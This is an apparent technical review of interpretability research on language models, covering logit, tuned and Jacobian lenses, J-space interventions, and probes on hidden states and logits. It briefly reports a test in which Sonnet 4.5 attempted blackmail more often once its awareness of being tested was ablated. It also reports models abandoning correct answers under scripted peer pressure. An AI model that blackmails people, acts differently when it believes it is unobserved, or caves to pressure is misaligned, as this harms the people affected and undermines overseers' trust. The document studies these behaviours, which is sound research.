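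| Part of the model | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| Feed-forward block, last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The gap alone doesn't establish Datta and colleagues' conclusion that these parts suppress the correct count. Suppose a middle layer gives "1" a probability of 2% and the correct "2" a probability of 1%. If later layers concentrate the probability on digits, the figures might become 60% and 30%. The gap would grow from 1 to 30 percentage points, but "1" would still be twice as likely as "2". The gap also has to be positive by the last layer because the sample includes only incorrect answers.

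Some evidence for suppression comes from activation patching. Datta and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different correct counts and copied parts of the model's internal activity from the first prompt into the second. If a part supports the first prompt's answer, copying its activity should make that answer more likely. But copying the activity of one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B lowered the model's preference for that answer by about 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. No single head stood out as carrying the count to the end of the prompt.

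The models also may not have worked out the requested count. A probe could learn to count a word's letters from a state that only records its spelling. Disabling the late blocks and checking whether the model counts better would test the suppression account more directly.

If the account is right, the failure happens before the unembedding, when the last layers add a stronger signal for the wrong digit to the residual stream. The unembedding then carries that signal into the logits. The correct count may remain in the final hidden state and even affect the logits, but the answer doesn't reflect it.

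### Testing whether the model uses a reading

A lens reading shows which tokens a state favors when decoded in a particular way, but not whether later layers use the content behind those tokens. If a lens shows "million" halfway through a model, for example, later layers may build on that prediction, overwrite it or leave it unused. Determining which of these happens requires intervening on the state.

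Belrose and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the tuned lens. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output when they replaced the state's component along each direction with its average. Then they made the same replacements in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens's output but hardly affected the model's.

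Even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's predictions by at least 0.002 bits, so some content that the lens largely missed still affected the model's output. The correlation is also a trend across directions, so it can't confirm any individual lens reading.

Other researchers pair their lenses with interventions for the same reason. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) used lenses to estimate that instruction-tuned models settle on a prediction in later layers than their base versions. It then swapped components between the two versions, and swapping the late feed-forward blocks had the strongest effect in both directions. Unlike the lens curves alone, the swaps are evidence that those blocks play a causal role.

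## The Jacobian lens and content the model could say but does not

A model's middle layers often represent words that never appear in its answer, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. The Jacobian lens finds these words by estimating how a small change to a middle layer would, on average, affect the model's current and later outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it on Claude models, which their company, Anthropic, develops. They found that a small part of the state strongly influences what the model reports and how it combines facts. The rest of the state can still affect the output, because the unembedding doesn't discard it.

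### From a small change to a list of words

A small change to the residual stream at one position in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers. It shifts the final hidden state at that position and, through attention, at later positions. A Jacobian matrix describes each shift. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes as entry j of the middle state changes.

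These rates differ from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂r(t′) / ∂r(ℓ, t) over all prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t.

Here r(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and r(t′) is the final hidden state at position t′. (For the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stopped one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.) The lens then applies the usual last steps:

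softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) r(ℓ, t))).

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this formula is the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers because little computation remains to change the state.

In the earlier toy example, a later layer swaps the state's two entries, so the logit lens shows the wrong token. That layer's Jacobian is the matrix that makes this swap. It turns the middle state (−1,2) into (2,−1), which gives the model's actual logits.

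Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from how the model uses that word in one context. In a question about Spain's capital, pushing the state toward "Spain" may mostly promote "Madrid". In many other texts, the same push would promote "Spain" itself, now or a few words later, so the average mainly reflects "Spain".

Including later positions is important because models often look up facts before they need them. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda also notes that when Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues left out later positions, their lens did only slightly better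 than the logit lens in their numerical tests.

### "Nine", then "seven"

In one experiment, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently evaluating 3² − 2. They applied the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". The readings at earlier layers included "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers gave "nine" and then "seven", the intermediate value and the answer. In the last layers the reading switched to "edly", the rest of the word. Neither number appeared in the output.

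At the last layer, the lens gives essentially the model's own logits, and "seven" has a logit there like every other token, so the unembedding didn't remove it here. The number goes unexpressed because the last layers make "edly" much more likely.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the model worked out the result than that it followed the instruction to think about it. The target almost never appeared in the readings when the prompt didn't mention it. Just mentioning the target made it appear in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little.

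To test whether models use such intermediate results, the researchers changed them. The lens assigns each token a vector, the token's row in the matrix W J(ℓ). For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readings included "spider". The researchers wrote the part of the state in the plane of the "spider" and "ant" vectors as a multiple of each vector added together, then swapped the two multiples. They left the part perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

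Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". It also makes it less likely that the "spider" vector already contains some of "8", which would let the swap change the answer directly.

### What the J-space is

There are more token vectors than dimensions, so they may span the entire residual stream. If they do, any state can be written as a weighted sum of token vectors in many different ways. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore limit each sum to a few token vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all such sums. A state's J-space component is the vector in this set closest to the state, and the remainder is the difference between the two.

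The toy unembedding with rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) shows that the remainder can affect the logits. If we take J(ℓ) to be the identity, ignore normalization and allow only one token vector at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The closest point to the state (2,1) is (1.5,1.5), on the third ray, which leaves a remainder of (0.5,−0.5). The full state gives logits of 2, 1 and 3, while the J-space component alone gives 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The remainder lies outside the J-space but changes the first two logits, so it isn't in the matrix's null space.

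A state can therefore lie outside the J-space because no small set of token vectors can reproduce it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) also stress that the J-space isn't a linear subspace in their invited comments, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-space shares units with everything else the model represents.

In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token vectors were active above chance at a typical position. After subtracting what the same number of random directions explained, they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the states. The share is small partly by definition, because 25 vectors can span at most 25 of the state's thousands of dimensions.

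The model also represents far fewer than 25 separate ideas at once, because related words tend to be active together. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens readings at any one comma, and only one or two in any single layer.

In roughly the first third of the model, the token vectors collapse into a small subspace, so the lens reads most directions weakly and its output is mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain such content but the lens fails to detect it. Barez and colleagues put the lens's useful range in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

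### Swapping a small part of a concept

To find out how much the J-space component contributes, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues first built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the model's state just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. A sum of up to 16 token vectors captured a median of only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance.

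They then asked the model to think of an item in a category such as sports, then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item for another, using either the J-space components of the two concept vectors or only the remainders. They scaled both kinds of change to the same length. In a second test, they swapped the unspoken intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions. For these concepts, the J-space component typically captured 10% to 15% of the variance.

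| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row reports a test of whether the remainder works indirectly, with later layers detecting the new concept in it and writing that concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. To block this route, the researchers first ran the model without any swap and recorded how strongly the relevant token vectors were present. They then swapped the remainder while holding those vectors at the recorded strengths at every position and layer. Almost all of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

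The comparison overstates the effect of the J-space component at its natural size. A part with 6% to 7% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length, so scaling both parts to the same length made the J-space component about four times as large, relative to the remainder, as it normally is. The result shows that a change in the J-space has much more effect than an equally long change elsewhere, but not that the J-space component normally accounts for most of the effect. Clamping has a similar problem, because it also holds the old concept in place, which may help preserve the old answer.

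The item-naming test is also partly circular, since the researchers chose token vectors for their effect on what the model says. The two-step questions are stronger evidence because the swapped concept isn't the answer. On these questions, the remainder alone changed the answer 28% of the time.

Later layers respond unusually strongly to the token vectors, which helps explain the vectors' influence. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the next feed-forward block amplified them up to about ten times as much as random directions.

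### Information used without a matching word

Models also use information that doesn't appear in the readings, or that appears there in a representation the task doesn't depend on. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" token vector for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

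Line length is an even clearer case. The model can continue text whose lines break at about the same column, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens readings while it did this, and swapping the token vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

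The character count therefore affected the output in both cases, through the logits for a line break in the first and the logits for a number in the second, but the lens showed it only in the second. This is strong evidence that content outside the J-space is not the same as content that the unembedding discards.

Removing the ten most active token vectors at each position had similarly uneven effects. When they were removed across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice knowledge questions about as well as before.

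### Comparison with the tuned lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also compared their lens with the tuned lens, which tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying Mars and then giving its color, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward.

On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts of the three lenses, and the tuned lens recovered the fewest. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector from another lens. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

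Nanda explains the difference by comparing regression with derivatives. The tuned lens is a kind of regression, so it learns to predict what the model usually outputs when a concept is present, including anything later layers compute from that concept. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives, which measure the effect of a tiny increase in the concept, too small to trigger much of that later processing. Averaging over prompts should also reduce the influence of later processing, since a step such as going from a country to its capital matters in only some prompts.

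### Replications and their limits

Nanda and two collaborators tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts to compute the average. They confirmed the main claims, but several results were weaker and two didn't replicate.

The lens worked on multilingual prompts and on words with typos. Swapping token vectors changed the model's reports only weakly. The tests on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, and Nanda thinks experimental error or a less capable model could be the cause.

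On the two-step questions, swapping the final answers worked better in Qwen than swapping the intermediate concepts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may differ by little more than a general "capital city" direction. Swapping France for another country could then change Paris to that country's capital without any intermediate step. The 17% difference in depth makes this explanation unlikely for Claude, but the Qwen test doesn't rule it out.

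The Jacobian lens did worse in an informal test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did in all 11 layers of the small model and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. This comparison measures next-token prediction, at which the Jacobian lens also did poorly in Claude. But in the GPT-2 models it was also worse than the logit lens at predicting words up to five positions later, which should be its strength.

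The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps. The result is still a reason to check the method on each new model, especially a small one. Davide and Collova (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found that the Jacobian lens did slightly better than the logit lens in Minerva-7B. In one comparison, the lenses disagreed on four cases, and all four favored the Jacobian lens, but four are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125).

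Like the other lenses, the Jacobian lens can show only single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed only "black". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues partly solved this by averaging the states just before about 12,700 common words and finding the direction that best distinguished each word from the others. These directions worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but they had some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer.

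Swapping number words rarely changed Sonnet 4.5's answers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that such swaps failed in all 48 attempts on models that run the same layers several times. These models may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or their number concepts may not line up with the vectors for number tokens.

Averaging can also hide content completely. Suppose a direction raises the logit of "yes" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. Its average effect is zero, even though it changes the logit in every context. J(ℓ) can therefore have a null space when the Jacobians for individual prompts have none. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports this concern with a toy model whose hidden states are known. The lens ranked those states by how coherent their effects were over time and across contexts.

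*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that averaging over positions favors words that are likely to come soon. One possible remedy, from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), is to sort the states at each layer into eight clusters and average the Jacobians within each cluster.

For these reasons, Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Nanda is particularly cautious about experiments in which the altered model then writes a long answer. In the blackmail scenario, when token vectors such as "fake" and "fictional" were removed, the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The model may have become less aware of the test, but it may also have become less able to write the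 words that would normally steer its reasoning.

### Agents that give in to a majority

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) later used the lens to examine what a model represents when it abandons a correct answer under social pressure. They asked models to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". The correct answer, Madrid, depends on the unstated fact that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain. After a model answered correctly, three scripted "agents" gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model had to answer again.

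Ni and Zou read the model's state just before its second answer. They chose which layers to examine in each model before collecting the test data. Their score is the share of those layers in which the original intermediate fact ranked among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated fact. The table gives average scores for cases in which the model gave in. For the last column, they hid the model's first answer from it.

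| Model | Gave in | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Three of the four models clearly still represented the original fact while stating the majority's answer. All four did so when they couldn't see their first answer, so they must have worked the fact out again from the question. These results don't show that the models privately believed their original answer.

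The gap between the lenses is less decisive than it looks. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the Jacobian lens did better on a separate set of questions. When they compared ranks without the top-100 cutoff, the logit lens also placed the original fact above the unrelated one in every model, though only marginally in Llama. The Jacobian lens kept its advantage only in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama.

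The unembedding also passed some of the information to the logits, including a trace of "Spain" when the model answered "Rome". The original fact was still among the model's top 100 output tokens more often than the unrelated one.

To test whether the models could still use the fact, Ni and Zou added its vector to the state. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added the vector for an unrelated fact. Adding the fact's vector had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Gemma's score was about as high as Qwen3.6-27B's, so adding a fact's vector doesn't necessarily restore the answer even when the fact is readable.

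A low score is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator told the models which answer to give regardless of their own, the score was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and close to zero in the others. A model given the answer may not work out its own, in which case the unembedding would have no such answer to discard.

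## How much probes find in the hidden state, the logits and the answer

A model's final logits hold much more information than its answer. Researchers have measured this by training probes to predict the same facts from hidden states and from logits. When a model answers yes or no about an object in a picture, a few dozen logits reveal that object's color almost as well as the hidden states do, but those logits reveal much less about the other objects. On factual questions, probes on hidden states often identify the right answer better than simple scores based on output probabilities do, though a better output-based score can shrink that advantage considerably.

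### Questions about one object in a picture

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They showed the models computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects and asked for a one-word reply to questions such as "Is there a yellow sphere in the image?" The yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, while the image also shows the sphere's size and material and the number of other objects.

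They trained linear probes to predict such facts from the model's state as it was about to answer, and tested them on new images. The richest input was the residual stream at whichever layer worked best, and the poorest was the final logits of "yes" and "no" alone. Other probes used larger sets of final logits, with sizes in multiples of L, the number of layers (33 to 41 in these models). The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the probes predict the object in the question.

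| What the probe receives | Target color (accuracy) | Target size (accuracy) | Number of background objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| L logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| 2L logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 5L logits | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 15L logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
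| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Only the top 20 logits visible | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.63 to 0.67 | 1.55 to 1.67 |

With two logits, the probe recovers almost nothing. With L logits, it recovers the target's color as well as it can from the hidden state, but achieves only about a third of the possible improvement in counting background objects. Even with 15L logits, about 500 to 600 numbers, it counts them noticeably worse than it does from the hidden state.

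The probes did even worse at identifying which colors, shapes, sizes and materials occurred among the background objects. For two of these properties, accuracy was 65% to 67% from the best hidden state but only 50% to 51%, hardly better than guessing, from 15L logits.

The question always names the target's shape, so a probe can score perfectly on shape without any information from the image. It often names a color or another property too. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore compared properties that the question mentioned with ones it left out. Probes predicted the mentioned properties better, but they also predicted the others with high accuracy, even from L/2 logits.

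Results were similar for photographs. When Qwen3-VL-8B was asked about something other than whether a person was in the picture, a probe predicted whether one was with 94% accuracy from the model's best hidden state, 50% from two logits, 73% from 2L logits and 92% from 13L logits.

### What a user could see

To choose the sets of logits in the table, Fedzechkina and colleagues ranked tokens by the highest logit each reached anywhere in the training data, then used the same tokens for every image. A set could therefore include a token that was very unlikely for the image at hand, so the sets are not quite what a user would get by asking for a model's most likely tokens.

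To imitate a commercial service, they hid every logit outside the top 20 for each image and replaced it with the smallest visible value. Accuracy on color then fell from 0.84 to 0.37 for the set of L tokens. It was higher for the set of 15L, at 0.48, presumably because a larger set includes more of the tokens that reach the top 20 only for certain images. The presence of a person became almost undetectable, with accuracy between 52% and 58%. About 100 examples were enough for an attacker to beat guessing, although accuracy kept improving up to around 5,000.

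Access to the model's internals would not always help much. A tuned lens can produce logits for "yes" and "no" at each of the L layers, or 2L numbers in total. A linear probe on these logits got the target's color right 62% of the time, compared with 85% for a probe on 2L final logits. The tuned lens logits were slightly better for counting background objects, with an error of 1.13 instead of 1.27.

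*The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that the logits for the first token of an answer are enough to identify unanswerable or deceptive questions about images. This information gradually fades at later tokens, so the full answer may contain less of it than the first token's logits.

### The best layer and the last layer

The hidden-state figures come from the layer where probes did best, usually in the middle of the model, but the unembedding acts only on the last layer's hidden state. If the last layers had already removed a fact, the table would make it look as if the unembedding had discarded it.

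According to an appendix to the Apple study, probes on the last layer typically do about as well as probes on the best layer. The drop in color accuracy from 0.85 to 0.14 therefore happens mostly after the last layer, when the probe loses access to all but two logits. But the appendix charts cover only image noise and properties of the target, so there is no last-layer figure for the number of background objects. Some of the difference between the errors of 0.60 and 0.84 for that number may arise in the late layers, as it did for the previous token in Kim's transformer.

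The rest of the difference needn't be due to the unembedding either, because the probes never received all the logits. Let S be the chosen set of tokens, W_S their rows in the unembedding matrix, and u the normalized final hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each logit by a weight and adds up the results. If b is its list of weights, it computes

b · (W_S u) = (W_Sᵀ b) · u.

So a probe on k logits is also a probe on the hidden state, restricted to directions that are weighted sums of those k tokens' rows. Adding logits relaxes this restriction, and using all of them removes it if W has full rank, because the weights b = W(WᵀW)⁻¹a reproduce any probe a · u. In that case, the best linear probe on all the logits is as good as the best one on the normalized final hidden state in exact arithmetic. With rounding and limited training data, the probe on the logits could still do worse.

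### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe can detect a property only if a single direction in the state separates the cases. Suppose a statement is true when the state is (1,1) or (−1,−1), and false when it is (1,−1) or (−1,1). The state contains the fact, because the product of its two entries is 1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false. But a linear probe, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the entries, can get at most three of the four cases right.

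A probe's accuracy can rise from layer to layer even though the model receives no new input. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a conclusion, and trained probes to tell whether the conclusion followed. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16. The premises were in the prompt from the start, and the layers turned them into a form in which a weighted sum of the hidden state's values could indicate whether the conclusion followed.

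A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarizes the usual criticisms: results depend on the probe's capacity and training data, probes can exploit superficial cues, and they can detect features that play no part in the model's task. The number of background objects is one such feature, since the model doesn't need it to say whether there is a yellow sphere.

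### Ranking answers to factual questions

Probes have also produced the best-known evidence that models encode facts they don't output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was not among them. Another language model labelled every answer as right or wrong.

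They define knowledge by how well a score ranks these answers. For one question,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

The score can be external, based only on the model's output probabilities, or internal, based on its hidden states. The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

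The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. P(True) was always the best external score, and the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes the B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table lists Gemma's scores for some of the answers.

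| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The probe ranked both correct answers first, although it gave each of them, even "Volvo Buses", less than a 50% chance of being correct. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

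On 7.2% of questions, the model never sampled a correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues call this ranking perfect knowledge, but it covers only the answers they collected. When there are few wrong answers, a probe will sometimes rank the right one first by luck.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

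*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that hidden states had a similar advantage for numbers. Linear models trained on hidden states with only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The paper compared hidden states with text, so the logits may have contained the better estimates too.

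### Why the right answer can stay improbable

The probe and the answer depend on different hidden states. The probe in *Inside-Out* reads a state that the model computes after seeing "Volvo Buses". To generate that answer, the model has to favor its first token in a state computed before it sees any candidate. A model may recognize a correct name in its input without being able to retrieve that name itself.

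The model also has to sample every token of a multi-token answer in turn, so the answer's probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. If an answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 1% at its step, the answer has a probability of one in 10,000, and the chance of never seeing it in 1,000 samples is about 90%.

Even within one state, a fact can affect the logits without changing which token has the highest logit. Suppose one entry of the state is 1 when a conclusion is valid and −1 when it isn't, and the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 5 plus this entry. The gap is then 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. The model gives "yes" a probability of 99.8% in the first case and 98.2% in the second, so greedy decoding always outputs "yes". Anyone who can see the two logits can still separate the cases perfectly by comparing the gap with 5 instead of 0.

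Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their conclusions, half of which they had made invalid with a small edit. Yet the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones 89% of the time. A single adjustment to the threshold on this difference, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had about the same effect, mainly by shifting the logits toward the ordinary threshold.

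| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between "yes" and "no" | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| AUC of the difference between the two logits | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the hidden-state probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe beat the difference between two logits by only about 0.01 in the larger models and by 0.08 in the smallest. These gaps don't measure what the unembedding discards, because the probe used a middle layer and the comparison left out all the other logits.

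The agreement was weaker on a task where the model tracked an ant's moves on a grid. For short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the logit difference 0.59. Neither found much for longer paths, which the model apparently couldn't follow. Villuri and colleagues used only artificial tasks and models of up to eight billion parameters, so their results don't directly refute the findings on factual recall.

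### Stronger comparisons

The definition in *Inside-Out* requires an internal score to beat every possible external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. They also trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores involved no training. It would be fairer to compare their probe with a second one trained on the logits from the same examples.

A weak external score can make the advantage of hidden states look larger than it is. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty labelled questions to compute a direction in the hidden states, then used it to choose between multiple-choice answers. The direction beat the probability of the answer's text by up to 32 percentage points on tests of factual knowledge and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But that probability was their main baseline, and in *Inside-Out* such scores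 always did worse than P(True).

Hidden states add only a little to fuller information about the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined hidden states with output information to predict which answers were wrong. Adding the hidden states raised AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task, checking whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were below 0.005, partly because the output information was already nearly sufficient to predict the errors.

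Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that more of the probes' signal remained after controlling for output confidence. The control removed 60% of the signal on average across 14 models, and Carmichael concludes that output-side methods can't recover the rest. But if the unembedding has full rank, the complete logits preserve all the information in the normalized final hidden state, so some method that uses them could recover any signal there. The conclusion can still hold for methods that use only summaries such as confidence, or for information that only earlier layers hold.

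Some probes may detect how hard a question is rather than whether an answer is right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the small models it tested, hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on other models' hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which could hide any advantage of a model's own states.

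The comparison in *Inside-Out* partly avoids this problem because it ranks answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty doesn't vary. But a probe can still detect familiarity rather than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, report that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. Some false answers produce states that largely overlap with those of true answers, and standard detectors miss them.

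### Facts that the question doesn't bring out

A fact can also be in a model's weights without reaching the final hidden state in a usable form. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it given the original text that preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might say where Oasis played its first concert but fail to name the band that played its first concert at that venue.

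GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge in earlier studies may also be knowledge that a model can recall when given the right context.

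*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways in which reasoning helps. The extra tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content, and stating related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Both change the final hidden state before the unembedding matrix is applied. When a model answers correctly only after such reasoning, its failure without reasoning may have come from the layers that should have retrieved the fact, and a different unembedding matrix might not have helped.
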